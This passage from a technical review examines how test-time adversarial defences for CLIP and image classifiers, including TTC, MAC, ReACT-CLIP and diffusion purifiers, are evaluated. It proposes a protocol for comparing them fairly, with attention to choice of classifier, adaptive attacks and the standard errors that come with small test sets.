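Four defences from late 2025 and 2026 build on the ideas behind TTC. FPT-Noise compares how the embedding changes under weak and strong noise, adjusts the strength of the counterattack for each image, and then averages over flipped and cropped copies as TTE does. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) presents MAC, which counterattacks both the original image and a slightly altered copy, then averages the predictions.

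*Backdoor as Probe* edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a strong signal there, then repairs only the images that produce that signal. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the embedding instead of the pixels. It averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of the image and moves the image's embedding past that average, by an amount that depends on how the image reacts to noise.

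| Defence | Versions of the original CLIP | Tested on fine-tuned CLIP | Attack that takes the defence into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | ViT-B/32 | TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE | Formula only |
| FPT-Noise | ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | TeCoA, PMG-AFT, FARE | No |
| MAC | ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14, ResNet-50 | No | Yes |
| Backdoor as Probe | ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 | No | Detector only |
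| ReACT-CLIP | ViT-B/32 | No | No |

Only Deng and colleagues repeated the swap to fine-tuned models. FPT-Noise added 52.41 points to the original CLIP but only 2.94 to TeCoA, 3.22 to PMG-AFT and 6.34 to FARE. Its lead over TTC shrank as well:

| Model | No defence | TTC | FPT-Noise | Lead of FPT-Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 2.70% | 39.17% | 55.11% | 15.94 |
| FARE | 29.07% | 32.85% | 35.41% | 2.56 |
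| PMG-AFT | 28.61% | 30.81% | 31.83% | 1.02 |

FARE alone scores 9 points higher here than in the study by Xing and colleagues, and adding TTC raises its score by 3.78 points instead of 13.85. Both groups report fine-tuning on TinyImageNet with the same attack settings, so naming the fine-tuning method isn't enough to identify the static model.

TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE appear in the tables both in Kim and Um and in Malik and colleagues, but as competing methods, with no test-time defence added. Fu and Zhang make the same kind of comparison in their survey, under what they call "the same experimental settings", and the network, budget and attack are indeed the same. On Food101, TeCoA scores 13.90% and TTC scores 57.84%, and Fu and Zhang conclude that training-free defences perform better.

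However, as in the comparison of DiffPure with AWP, the attacker knew everything about TeCoA but only half of the TTC system, so these scores don't show that TTC is better than TeCoA. Malik and colleagues argue that this kind of attack is practical because CLIP's weights are public and an attacker may not know what a user adds to them.

### Signs that the attacks are too weak

Some of the published numbers can't be worst-case accuracies. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, Kim and Um report that ViT-L/14 with MAC scored 31.3% under attack and 28.0% on clean images. The true robust accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy, though Kim and Um suggest that the counterattack repairs the embeddings exceptionally well.

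Label leakage, as Malik and colleagues call it, may be part of the cause. If CLIP already mislabels an image, an attack pushes the image's embedding further from the correct label. A defence that reverses the push may then carry the embedding past its starting point to the correct label, because the direction of the attack in effect reveals that label. CLIP mislabels most of the aircraft, so this could happen often. Malik and colleagues avoid the problem by attacking only images that CLIP labels correctly.

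Their own results are odd in a different way. Averaged over 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP's score rose from 58.47% at 1/255 to 61.04% at 4/255, and MAC's rose from 23.72% to 33.29% in the same table. True robust accuracy can't increase with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255.

Malik and colleagues explain that ReACT-CLIP leaves some weak perturbations uncorrected because they are harder to tell from clean images. An attacker who knew this would choose a weak perturbation even with a large budget. ReACT-CLIP's scores of about 60% at budgets up to 32/255 therefore show how well it recognises strong attacks that aren't designed to avoid detection, but not that it would resist an attacker who chose a weaker perturbation for that purpose.

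Results are inconsistent even for attacks that don't take the defence into account. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TTC scored 6.89% in tests by Deng and colleagues and 32.44% in tests by Malik and colleagues. The second figure covers nine datasets instead of 16, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points.

### Adaptive attacks on CLIP defences

In an appendix, Xing and colleagues describe how to attack TTC. The attacker replaces the counterattack with a single gradient step and then runs PGD on

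L( v( x + δ₀ + η∇‖v(x + δ₀) − v(x)‖ ), y ),

where δ₀ is random noise, η is the step size and L compares the resulting embedding with the text for the correct label y. They say that such an attack may break TTC, but they give no results for it. An attacker could also try to keep τ above 0.2. TTC would then add nothing but random noise, which on its own left CLIP with 3.86%.

Kim and Um did run an adaptive attack on MAC. At each PGD step, the attack passes the image through the full defence, then uses BPDA to compute the gradient as if the defence were the identity function. On ten datasets at 4/255, MAC's robust accuracy was 45.2% under a 100-step PGD attack on CLIP alone and 17.5% under the adaptive attack. TTC scored 6.8% and 2.4% under the same two attacks.

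Kim and Um stress that MAC still beats TTC. Two other defences in the comparison, R-TPT and MTA, scored 36.2% and 29.8%. But the attack was designed around MAC, so these scores don't show that either defence is more robust than MAC.

The 17.5% would still be a substantial gain over the original CLIP's 0.0%, but it may not hold under a better attack. MAC can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, twice the attacker's budget, so the identity function may approximate it poorly. The attack also draws only one random set of views per step instead of averaging over many.

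Wang and colleagues attacked the detector in *Backdoor as Probe* by raising the edited CLIP's classification loss while keeping the warning signal below its threshold. This reduced robust accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2% at 1/255. The attack ran for only ten steps and didn't account for the repair that follows detection. The repair includes a step that moves the image away from its current embedding, as TTC does. Adding this step raised average robust accuracy from 22.3% to 52.3% in their non-adaptive tests, so the attack left out the part of the defence that contributes most.

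*ATAC* (2025) presents another correction method for CLIP and also reports some robustness against adaptive attacks, more than other test-time defences have. As with MAC and *Backdoor as Probe*, the evidence comes from the defence's own developers. There seems to be no independent study of CLIP defences like the one by Croce and colleagues for image classifiers. The closest thing for TTC is the test by Kim and Um, but they were promoting a competing defence and designed their attack for that defence rather than for TTC.

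## Rules and protocols for a fair comparison

Researchers have published detailed advice on how to attack a test-time defence, but much less on which classifier to use with it. An evaluator has to choose the attack and the classifier before comparing purifiers, and needs enough test images to tell a real gain from chance.

### What the published guidelines cover

General guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 include warning signs of overestimated robustness, such as a one-step attack that does more damage than a many-step one. Croce and colleagues found that the same signs apply to test-time defences, and ended their 2022 re-evaluation with six further recommendations:

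1. Compute perturbations on the static model and try them on the defended system. Other public models can also serve as the source. Where the attack fails, pass on the perturbation with the highest loss and not the clean image.
2. Use attacks that need no gradients, such as Square and RayS, to check that the defended system is more robust than its static model.
3. Run a strong gradient attack on the whole system if possible. APGD with several losses and restarts was reliable in most of their cases.
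4. If the gradients fail, because a step has no derivative or the purifier runs for too many iterations, use BPDA and try more than one approximation.
5. If the defence is random, average the gradients over many draws or fix the random seed at each attack step.
6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it does more damage than attacks that ignore the defence.

The second recommendation is to use the static model as the point of comparison. None of the six recommendations covers how to choose that model, so two groups could follow all of them and still publish scores that can't be used to compare their purifiers.

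Lee and Kim adapted this advice to diffusion purifiers. They recommend using PGD with averaged gradients instead of AutoAttack, and computing the gradients directly through the whole purifier. If that takes too much memory, they recommend computing them through a shortened purifier rather than with the adjoint method. The choice of attack can matter a lot. In their tests, ADP's accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD.

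RobustBench instead limits which defences it accepts, for reasons Croce and colleagues give in the paper that introduced it. It excludes models with zero gradients because evaluators must then use weaker gradient-free attacks, or BPDA, which is hard to standardise. It excludes random models because they can give different labels on different runs, which changes even the definition of robust accuracy. It also excludes models that run an optimisation loop at prediction time, because the loop makes computing the gradient very difficult or extremely compute-intensive.

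They acknowledged that these rules could bias the leaderboard and promised to lift them if reliable standard tests became available. In May 2026, Croce and colleagues' documentation for the software still listed all three restrictions, with an exception for defences with provable guarantees. The benchmark therefore still excludes most purifiers, but it is useful for comparing them because it supplies public classifiers with well-tested robust accuracies.

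### How RobustBench lists defences added to a robust model

A few add-on defences do meet the rules. SODEF is one, since its extra layer is deterministic, has usable gradients and solves a differential equation instead of an optimisation problem. RobustBench gives two robust accuracies for every model, one from AutoAttack and one from the most damaging evaluation known, and ranks the models by the second. It also lists two models with MeanSparse, an operator that developers insert into a network after training. The entries for all three name the model underneath, so readers can work out the gain. These are the figures from April 2026:

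| Add-on and base model | Base model, best known | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF on a WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | +4.70 | −2.36 |
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | +1.57 | −0.61 |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | +1.01 | −2.13 |

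All three defences appear to help under AutoAttack but score below their base models under a better attack. The leaderboard flags SODEF's AutoAttack score as potentially unreliable, but not the other two defences' scores. It ranks SODEF 16th and its base model 11th, whereas ranking by AutoAttack alone would put SODEF fifth.

The second row also affects a figure used earlier. The 75.28% that Bunzel recorded for RobustBench's most robust model is the AutoAttack score of a network with MeanSparse. That network's best known robust accuracy is 73.10%, which puts it behind its own base model, the current leader at 73.71%. The correction is too small to change the earlier comparison with purifiers.

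SODEF's base model differs slightly from its static model. According to its code page, *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* kept the base model's weights fixed but retrained the final layer. Clean accuracy rose from 92.23% to 93.73%, and the listing can't show how much of the gain came from the retraining.

### Four ways to choose the classifier

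An evaluator can test whether purifiers have any effect by putting each one in front of the same standard classifier. The static score is then zero, so the whole score is a gain. Lee and Kim did this with RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10. The main objection is that scores can't fall below zero, so the test hides any harm a purifier does, and that the result is a poor guide to how the purifier would perform with other classifiers, especially robust ones.

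To test whether a purifier is worth adding to an already robust classifier, the evaluator should use the strongest adversarially trained classifier available. Improving on that classifier would be an advance, because no static model could match the resulting system. But the possible gains are small. RobustBench's leader has 93.68% clean accuracy, which leaves a purifier about 20 points to recover. A gain of one or two points is hard to separate from sampling error or weaknesses in the attack. The strongest model also changes quickly. The AWP classifier used in several of the comparisons discussed earlier has 60.04% robust accuracy and ranked 33rd in April 2026.

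Testing every purifier with both kinds of classifier reveals whether the ranking depends on the classifier, which neither of the simpler designs can show. But it takes a lot of computing, because five purifiers and two classifiers make ten defended systems, each of which needs its own tuning and adaptive attack. Lee and Kim estimate that attacking a diffusion purifier takes almost ten days on one graphics card, so the attacks alone could take about a hundred days.

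The last option is to let each group enter its best complete system, with any classifier it likes, as long as all the systems take about the same time per prediction. This suits a buyer who can choose every part of the system and cares only about the result. It is also fair to methods that need a specially trained classifier. But the comparison can't show which part of a system is responsible for its result, and equal computation is hard to define. Croce and colleagues measured time as a multiple of the static model's, but they note that the architecture, the hardware and how well the code is optimised all affect this ratio.

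Under a rule that equalises running time, a purifier must be compared with a larger static model. RobustBench lists two networks that Wang and colleagues trained with the same general method. Robust accuracy is 67.31% for the WideResNet-28-10 and 70.69% for the WideResNet-70-16, although the larger network also had more training images. A purifier that adds two points to the smaller network but takes as long to run as the larger one would be a poor use of that time.

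For a paper that proposes a purifier, the crossed design is the best default, even if it has to be small. Two purifiers and two classifiers are enough to detect a change in the ranking. The two classifiers should have the same architecture, so that they differ only in training. RobustBench has a suitable pair of WideResNet-28-10 networks for CIFAR-10. Its standard network has 94.78% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and Wang and colleagues' network has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy.

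### A protocol, step by step

1. Fix the perturbation budget, the checkpoints and the preprocessing before running anything. Small differences are common. Several RobustBench entries, including TRADES, use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The SODEF developers give the pretrained TRADES network a clean accuracy of 85.48%, while RobustBench gives 84.92%, so the two groups either used different weights or processed the images differently. Preprocessing includes resizing and cropping, which can affect a ranking. In 2022 the RobustBench team found that its code was resizing ImageNet test images with added blur and noise that were already the right size. Correcting this changed the order of the top two models.

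2. Measure the static models on the same images that the defended systems will face. Compare the results with RobustBench, which works as a calibration. If an attack leaves an ordinary network several points above its best-known score, and sampling error can't explain it, the attack is too weak to use on anything harder.

3. Tune each purifier separately for each classifier, with the same number of trials and on images that are not in the test set. Lee and Kim point out that developers train diffusion models without adversarial examples, so there is no natural way to validate a purifier's settings. The evaluator has to attack the validation images too, and with a strong attack, because a weak one may favour whichever setting disrupts gradients most. The settings matter a great deal. *TARO* has a weight that balances what the diffusion model restores at low and at high noise. Changing it from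 0.5 to 1.5 to 3.0 moved robust accuracy from 73.56% to 87.04% to 55.79%. The best setting may also differ between classifiers. In Lee and Kim's experiments, more noise raised a standard classifier's score and lowered those of two robust ones.

4. Attack every defended system adaptively. Giving each purifier the same number of attack steps is not enough, because the attack may have converged on one and not on another. A better rule is to double the steps and the random draws until the score stops falling, as Li and colleagues did for DiffPure. This still can't reveal a gradient that is systematically wrong, so the evaluator should also try at least two ways of computing it.

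5. Add transferred perturbations. Compute some on each static model and some on the other purifiers in the comparison, and pass on the highest-loss perturbation for every image, including those on which the attack failed. Try all of them on the static models as well, so that both sides of the subtraction face the same collection.

6. Take the worst case for each image. An image counts as correct only if the system labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose that, of 100 images, one attack leaves 50 correct and another leaves 55, but only 40 survive both. The robust accuracy is then 40%, not 50%.

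7. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy, gain and cost in one table, with the number of images that each purifier rescued and broke. Publish the list of test images and the result for each one.

With a random purifier, the worst-case rule can count an image as a failure because of one unlucky draw. A system that labels an attacked image correctly on 95% of draws has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten draws. The evaluator should therefore average the prediction over many draws, as *Stochastic Security* recommends. The purifier's developers must then also use that average in the deployed system, and the evaluator must include the time it takes in the defence's running time.

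### Copied scores and classifiers that come with the defence

Rerunning every earlier method takes time, so most papers copy some scores. Copied scores should be left out of the ranking and listed in a separate part of the table, each with its classifier, static score, attack and number of images. For example, DISCO scored 85% with a standard WideResNet-28-10 under an attack on the classifier alone, but Lee and Kim list 47.18% for it under BPDA and 0% under an attack with direct gradients. A new purifier could look much worse or much better depending on which of these scores a paper copied.

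If the developers have not released code, the evaluator can reimplement the defence, as Croce and colleagues did for HD. The reimplementation should first reproduce the published result under the published attack. Otherwise, a low score could come from a mistake in the new code.

Some defences, such as SOAP and the adversarially trained version of thermometer encoding, need a specially trained classifier, so they can't easily run with a shared one. Running such a method on an ordinary checkpoint would test something its developers never proposed. The evaluator should instead report up to three controls.

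If the purifier can be switched off, comparing the full method with its own classifier alone shows what the purifier adds at prediction time. Comparing the method with a network of the same architecture and standard training shows what the whole method adds, including its special training. Comparing it with a network of that architecture adversarially trained on the same images shows whether it beats the obvious alternative.

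A method whose purifier can't be switched off, such as thermometer encoding, has no static model in the strict sense. Its score belongs in a comparison of complete systems, and a paper should not report a gain for the purifier.

### How many test images are enough

If a system labels a share p of n test images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The true accuracy is usually within two standard errors of the measured one. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points for 64 images, 2.2 for 512, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. If a defence scores 50% on 64 images, its true accuracy is therefore probably between about 37% and 63%.

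An example in Croce and colleagues' software guide shows how inaccurate a robustness estimate from a small sample can be. An adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 59.53% under all four parts of AutoAttack, but it scored 52% on 50 images under only two of those parts. Using fewer parts makes the attack weaker, so the lower score is due to sampling error. The standard error for 50 images is about 7 points, so a difference of this size is unsurprising.

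The spread that papers report after a score often leaves out the error from the choice of test images. Lee and Kim ran each test five times on the same 512 images, so their spread shows only how much the result varies with the random draws.

When two systems face the same images, the error of their difference is smaller than these figures suggest. Images that both systems get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Let b be the number of images that the purifier rescues and c the number that it breaks. Then

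gain = (b − c) / n, with standard error √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Suppose the static model has 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 images, and the defence corrects 60 of its errors but introduces 40 new ones. The gain is 2.0 points, with a standard error of √(100 − 0.4) / 1,000, or 1.0 point. If the two systems had been tested on different sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and a gain of 2.0 points would be weak evidence that the defence helps.

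Even with pairing, this result is borderline. If the purifier were as likely to break an image as to rescue it, chance alone would split the 100 changed images 60 to 40 or more unevenly, in either direction, almost 6% of the time.

The certainty of a gain depends on how many images the purifier saves and loses. A purifier that saves 25 images and loses 5 gains 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.5, while one that saves 210 and loses 190 gains the same 2.0 points with a standard error of 2.0. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone.

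The formula also gives the test size needed. If a purifier changes the outcome on 10% of images, an evaluator needs about 4,000 test images to reduce the standard error to half a point, which is roughly what it takes to detect a gain of one point. Testing that many may be impractical for a slow diffusion purifier. The paper can then report a range for the gain, such as −2 to +4 points, which is more useful than a ranking based on chance.

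None of these errors includes adversarial examples that the attack missed, and more images don't help with those.

### A model results table

The numbers below are invented. Two purifiers, X and Y, each run in front of a standard classifier and an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, on the same 1,000 images. Robust accuracy is the share of images classified correctly under every attack. Prediction time is a multiple of the smaller classifier's.

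| Classifier | Purifier | Clean | Robust | Rescued / broken | Gain (standard error) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 94.8% | 0.0% | – | – | 1× |
| Standard | X | 91.0% | 44.0% | 440 / 0 | +44.0 (1.6) | 20× |
| Standard | Y | 93.5% | 12.0% | 120 / 0 | +12.0 (1.0) | 3× |
| Robust | None | 92.4% | 67.0% | – | – | 1× |
| Robust | X | 89.5% | 61.0% | 30 / 90 | −6.0 (1.1) | 20× |
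| Robust | Y | 92.0% | 68.5% | 40 / 25 | +1.5 (0.8) | 3× |
| Larger robust | None | 93.2% | 72.0% | – | – | 3× |

Someone who has to keep the standard classifier should choose X if its running time is acceptable. X clearly harms the robust classifier. Y may improve it, but the gain is slightly less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it. Even if the gain is real, the larger network without a purifier scores 3.5 points higher than the smaller one with Y and takes the same time.

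A table with only the best row for each purifier would show Y ahead by 7.5 points and omit X's large advantage with the standard classifier.

### Three recent papers against the protocol

Li and colleagues' paper on ADBM appeared at a 2025 conference, and *AMRM-Pure* and *TARO* are from 2026. All three test purifiers with standard classifiers, so their results show how well the purifiers protect an undefended network, but not whether the purifiers would improve a robust one. The papers differ in how well they make this narrower comparison.

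| | Li and colleagues | *AMRM-Pure* | *TARO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the main CIFAR-10 comparison | One WideResNet-70-16 | WideResNet-28-10 or WideResNet-70-16, depending on the row | One WideResNet-28-10 |
| Most complete gradient attack on the system | PGD, 200 steps, full gradients | PGD, 200 steps, full gradients | AutoAttack through the full optimisation |
| Images in that attack | 512 | 512 | 128 |
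| How the paper reports cost | Number of denoising steps | Seconds per batch | As a limitation, not beside the scores |

Li and colleagues come closest to the protocol. They attacked DiffPure again themselves before comparing it with ADBM, and they checked that a longer attack didn't lower its score. But they used too few images. ADBM's lead of 5.5 points over the five-step version of DiffPure would have a standard error of about 3.1 points if the two scores came from independent samples. Comparing the two defences image by image would probably give a smaller error and show whether the lead is real.

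*AMRM-Pure* names the classifier in every row, so a reader can at least see that its own purifiers run with the smaller network and some of the others with the larger one. Its scores for DiffPure and ADBM match Li and colleagues' results and were almost certainly copied from them. The DiffPure row is the five-step version, which scored 3.6 points lower than the original 100-step version. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the best new purifier is about 20 points ahead.

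The paper's comparison with adversarial training is less sound. It switches to AutoAttack for fairness, and its best purifier scores 75.83%, against 63.35% for an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 by Wang and colleagues. But the paper notes that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and using one attack for both systems is unfair if it works properly on only one. Under the 200-step attack, the purifier scores 62.13%, about level with the static model's 63.35%. Wang and colleagues' better version of that network, trained on 20 million synthetic images instead of one million, scores 67.31% on RobustBench.

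*AMRM-Pure* gives useful but incomplete running times. Its best purifier took 29.73 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32, compared with 12.39 seconds for DiffPure. The table omits the running time of the static classifier alone, so readers can't calculate how many times longer each defence takes.

*TARO* rightly includes a row for the undefended classifier and reruns the closest earlier method, AAOpt, with the same classifier, diffusion model and attack. The problem is the attack behind its main results, which takes only 20 steps and approximates the gradient through the purifier. The calibration step would have raised doubts about this attack. The main table lists robust accuracies of 64.95% and 66.01% for two adversarially trained networks whose clean accuracies almost exactly match those of two models on RobustBench. The best-known scores for those models are 61.04% and 63.38%.

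The more complete attack changes the ranking of the purifiers. TARO-2, the basic version with two noise levels, scored 88.27% in the main test and 71.09% under the more complete attack. Score-Opt-O, an earlier method that also optimises the image, scored 64.96% and 74.22% respectively. TARO-2 thus goes from 23 points ahead to 3 points behind. Taking the lower score for each purifier puts TARO-2 ahead by 6 points, but its score on 128 images has a standard error of 4 points, and the two tests used different numbers of images. A proper worst-case comparison would need both attacks to be run on the same images.

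A combined version, TARO-2-AA, adds a learned model of the perturbations. It was much more robust, scoring 87.50% under the more complete attack. AAOpt scored 85.54%, a difference of two or three images out of 128.
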